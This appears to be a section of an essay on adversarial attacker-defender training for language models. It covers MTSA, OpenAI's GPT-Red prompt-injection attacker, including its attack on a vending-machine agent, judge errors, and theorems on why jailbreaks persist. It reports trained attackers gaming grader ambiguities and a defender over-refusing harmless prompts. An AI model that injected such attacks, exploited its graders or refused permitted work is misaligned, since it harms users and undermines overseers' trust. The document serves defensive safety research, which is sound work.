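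A harmful reply can result from something the model said several turns earlier, just as a crash can result from an action many steps before it. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore trained on conversations of up to five turns and scored each reply by how the conversation ended. They ran three rounds, each with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

Both models improved. The first-round attacker succeeded in 67 per cent of conversations against the original version of Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the third-round attacker succeeded in 74.5 per cent. The table shows the third-round attacker's success rate against each defender.

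| Defender | Original | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.5% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 24.0% |

The success rates of two attack methods not used in training also fell against Zephyr, from 43.5 to 12.5 per cent and from 57.5 to 19.5 per cent, so the defender had learned to resist more than the attacker it was trained against. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker learned from hand-made templates, which limited the variety of its attacks. Attacks that the templates did not cover may still succeed.

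### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run the loop on a much larger scale, mainly against prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. They call it the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. Each exercise goes roughly as follows:

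1. The system chooses a task for the defender, such as searching the web or writing code, and gives the attacker a harmful goal and one place where it may insert material.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and revises them.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real attacker could not carry out.
4. The defender encounters the final attack partway through its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also completes the task.

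In smaller experiments with this method, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dropped when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. With only one defender, attackers tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used a varied group. The group resembles the store of strategies in the double oracle algorithm, though again without exact best responses.

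Wallace and colleagues also compared ways of producing attacks for the defender to train on. Training against an attacker that trained alongside the defender gave better protection than training against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed one could test its draft attacks.

OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against each release from GPT-5.3 onwards in scenarios from a public competition. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release and was below 4 per cent for GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on a benchmark of direct injections as GPT-5.5, which was four months older.

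The attacker also did well outside its training settings. In the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, it found more successful attacks than the human competitors had. After practising in a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

GPT-5.6's results outside training were more mixed. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and the entire domain of coding agents. On these unseen tests, it resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. It resisted all the human attacks from the competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. It also resisted 95.9 per cent of attacks in one class of direct injection, compared with 5.2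 per cent for GPT-5.1.

The success rate of less than 4 per cent is for the same attacker that had supplied GPT-5.6's training examples. Wallace and colleagues report no results for an attacker trained against GPT-5.6, and they expect more robust models to help train stronger attackers. The low rate therefore does not rule out the possibility that new counterexamples will keep appearing indefinitely.

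### Whether the hardening can finish

OpenAI describes this work as ongoing. In December 2025, it called the hardening of its Atlas browser agent continuous, and in July 2026 it presented GPT-Red as a way for current models to make future ones safer. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved" and hope that stronger attackers and defenders will let them keep pace with new threats.

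For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many forbidden requests. That is over five times the GPU hours used by all nine attacks in the Go loop combined, and on faster processors. The company said it would keep searching while the model was in use, and would reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks people reported.

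Ariel Fogel of the software-security organisation OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

By October 2026, OpenAI had reported defence rates for GPT-6 Sol of 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each indirect attack had an independent 2.87 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual number may differ.

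### More prompts than any loop can test

The counting proof for finitely many inputs covers language models in principle, because they accept prompts of limited length. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and the proof allows up to one round for each. The proof also requires a consistent learner, but gradient training can undo earlier repairs, as happens in model editing.

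As with the earlier bounds, repair loops in practice need far fewer rounds than the bound allows. It is hard to know when to stop, because a trained attacker's failure to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

Building a verifier is hard even for a single prompt. A language model normally picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so the possible replies form an enormous branching tree. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that computes a guaranteed bound on the probability of a harmful reply by exploring selected parts of this tree. The researchers plan to extend the method from single prompts to distributions of prompts. Even then, a low average risk would not rule out a few very dangerous prompts, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

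### Mistakes by the judge

False alarms matter more as the defender improves. Suppose a judge flags every real violation but also 1 per cent of acceptable replies. If the defender breaks its rules in 20 per cent of its replies, about 4 per cent of the flagged replies are false alarms. Once repairs have reduced violations to 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent are false alarms. Further training would then mostly teach the defender to avoid acceptable replies.

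Training also leads an attacker to exploit the grading program's mistakes, because it gets the same reward for a reply wrongly marked as a violation as for a real violation. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules to get reasonable replies counted as violations. They also note that errors and ambiguity in their tests sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100 per cent.

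Human ratings are an imperfect standard for checking judges. Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the judge of whether a reply served the original request by comparing its scores on 100 exchanges with those of three human raters, all co-authors of the study. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human average, but agreement between pairs of raters ranged only from 0.47 to 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

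Training can magnify the judge's errors. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse training that maximises a judge's score r with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible solution gives each reply y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

where π₀(y) is its original probability and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the judge scores a bad reply 0.5 too high and λ is 0.1, the error multiplies that reply's weight by e⁵, or about 148. If λ is 0.05, the factor is about 22,000. Weaker penalties allow larger repairs but also make the model exploit the judge's mistakes more. Averaging the scores of several judges helps when their errors cancel out, but not when they share the same error.

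### Safe but unhelpful

A model that refuses everything would pass any test that counts only harmful replies. Such a test sets a realisable but useless specification, so the repair loop also has to measure helpfulness. OpenAI did this by rewarding the defender only if it also completed its task.

The first CHASE defender answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but complied with only 44 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 92 per cent of the XSTest prompts that mentioned something dangerous in a safe context, such as a game or a story. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation marked out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues report these side effects only for the first defender, so the later falls in the harm score may have come partly from refusing more harmless requests.

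In MTSA, Zephyr's MT-Bench score hardly changed, from 6.76 to 6.78. Guo and colleagues report contradictory results on wrongful refusals. One of their tables shows an improvement on XSTest, but they write in the text that wrongful refusals increased by 5.62 per cent.

The rules also vary between users and change over time. OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive abilities in cybersecurity and biology for trusted users, so whether a reply is right can depend on who asked. When a developer relaxes a rule, refusals that the model learned under the old rule become mistakes. Giving an agent access to email also gives attackers a new way to reach it, through messages. The counting proof assumes a fixed specification, so its count has to restart after each such change.

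### A theorem about rare behaviour

Even with a perfect judge and fixed rules, repair may be unable to remove every failure. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, making a behaviour rare is not enough to prevent a prompt from bringing it out.

They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components,

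P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well and α is the weight of the bad component before the model reads any prompt. Training may make α tiny. But a prompt s changes the weights as evidence changes beliefs in Bayes' rule, so the odds of the bad component become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

A prompt s that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ therefore gives the bad component more weight. Wolf and colleagues assume that each additional sentence drawn from P₋ raises log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) by more than a fixed β on average. The odds of the bad component then grow exponentially with prompt length.

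To measure the effect, they score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They assume that P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. Some prompt of about

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Here log is the natural logarithm, and ε can be as small as one likes.

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. If further training makes the bad component another billion times rarer, the formula gives about nine, and the guarantee disappears only when α = 0.

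Other common defences also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer starts every conversation with instructions to behave well, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates n replies and returns the best-behaved one, the formula adds (log n)/β sentences, which is about 1.4 for n = 1,000 and β = 5.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Nobody can extract a model's real bad component, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. They estimated that a prompt of about three sentences would be enough to make the model disagreeable, and the length that actually worked was similar. β was about five times as large after safety training as before it. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that the training may have made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring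 out.

If the assumptions hold and prompts can be long enough, every repair that leaves α above zero also leaves a counterexample. A loop that uses a verifier would then never stop, while one that uses a falsifier could stop, but failures would remain.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem does not apply to every behaviour with a positive probability, although *Emergence World* (2026) summarises it that way. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence harmful with probability 1/1,000, so no prompt can make harmful sentences more likely. The theorem does not cover this model. A component that always misbehaved would produce only harmful sentences, so the model would have to produce a run of n harmful sentences with probability at least α, however large n is. The actual probability is 1/1,000ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed α.

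The assumption is more plausible for language models, because their output depends on the preceding text. But it still requires a component that stays bad under every prompt and can be distinguished from the good one no matter how long the text is. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of the result still holds if the difference between the two shrinks slowly.

The limit on prompt length offers little protection. With β = 5 and room for 10,000 sentences, the prompt length given by the formula exceeds the limit only if α is below about 10^−21,700. Even then, a shorter prompt might work, because the formula gives a sufficient length, not the shortest possible one.

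The theorem also doesn't show how hard it is to find such a prompt without access to the bad component. The experiment with a stand-in suggests that an attacker may not need the real component, but training a stand-in takes work. *Emergence World* concludes that training and filtering make attacks harder but aren't a sufficient guarantee on their own.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar result without the two components. They model whole passages instead of single sentences, and let the attacker change how a request is worded but not what it is about. They prove that, under their assumptions, safety training cannot rule out jailbreaks if it leaves harmful passages among the model's possible replies. The theorem doesn't cover models that give the same response to every request, such as one that always refuses. They also propose a change to the training objective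 that made models safer in their tests. This is compatible with the theorem because training can reduce the number of successful attacks without eliminating them.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves limits on programs that rewrite prompts before they reach the model, if small changes to a prompt cause only small changes in the result and harmless prompts stay usable. Its theorems do not cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, filters that switch abruptly from allowing to blocking, or systems in which a person reviews the model's actions.
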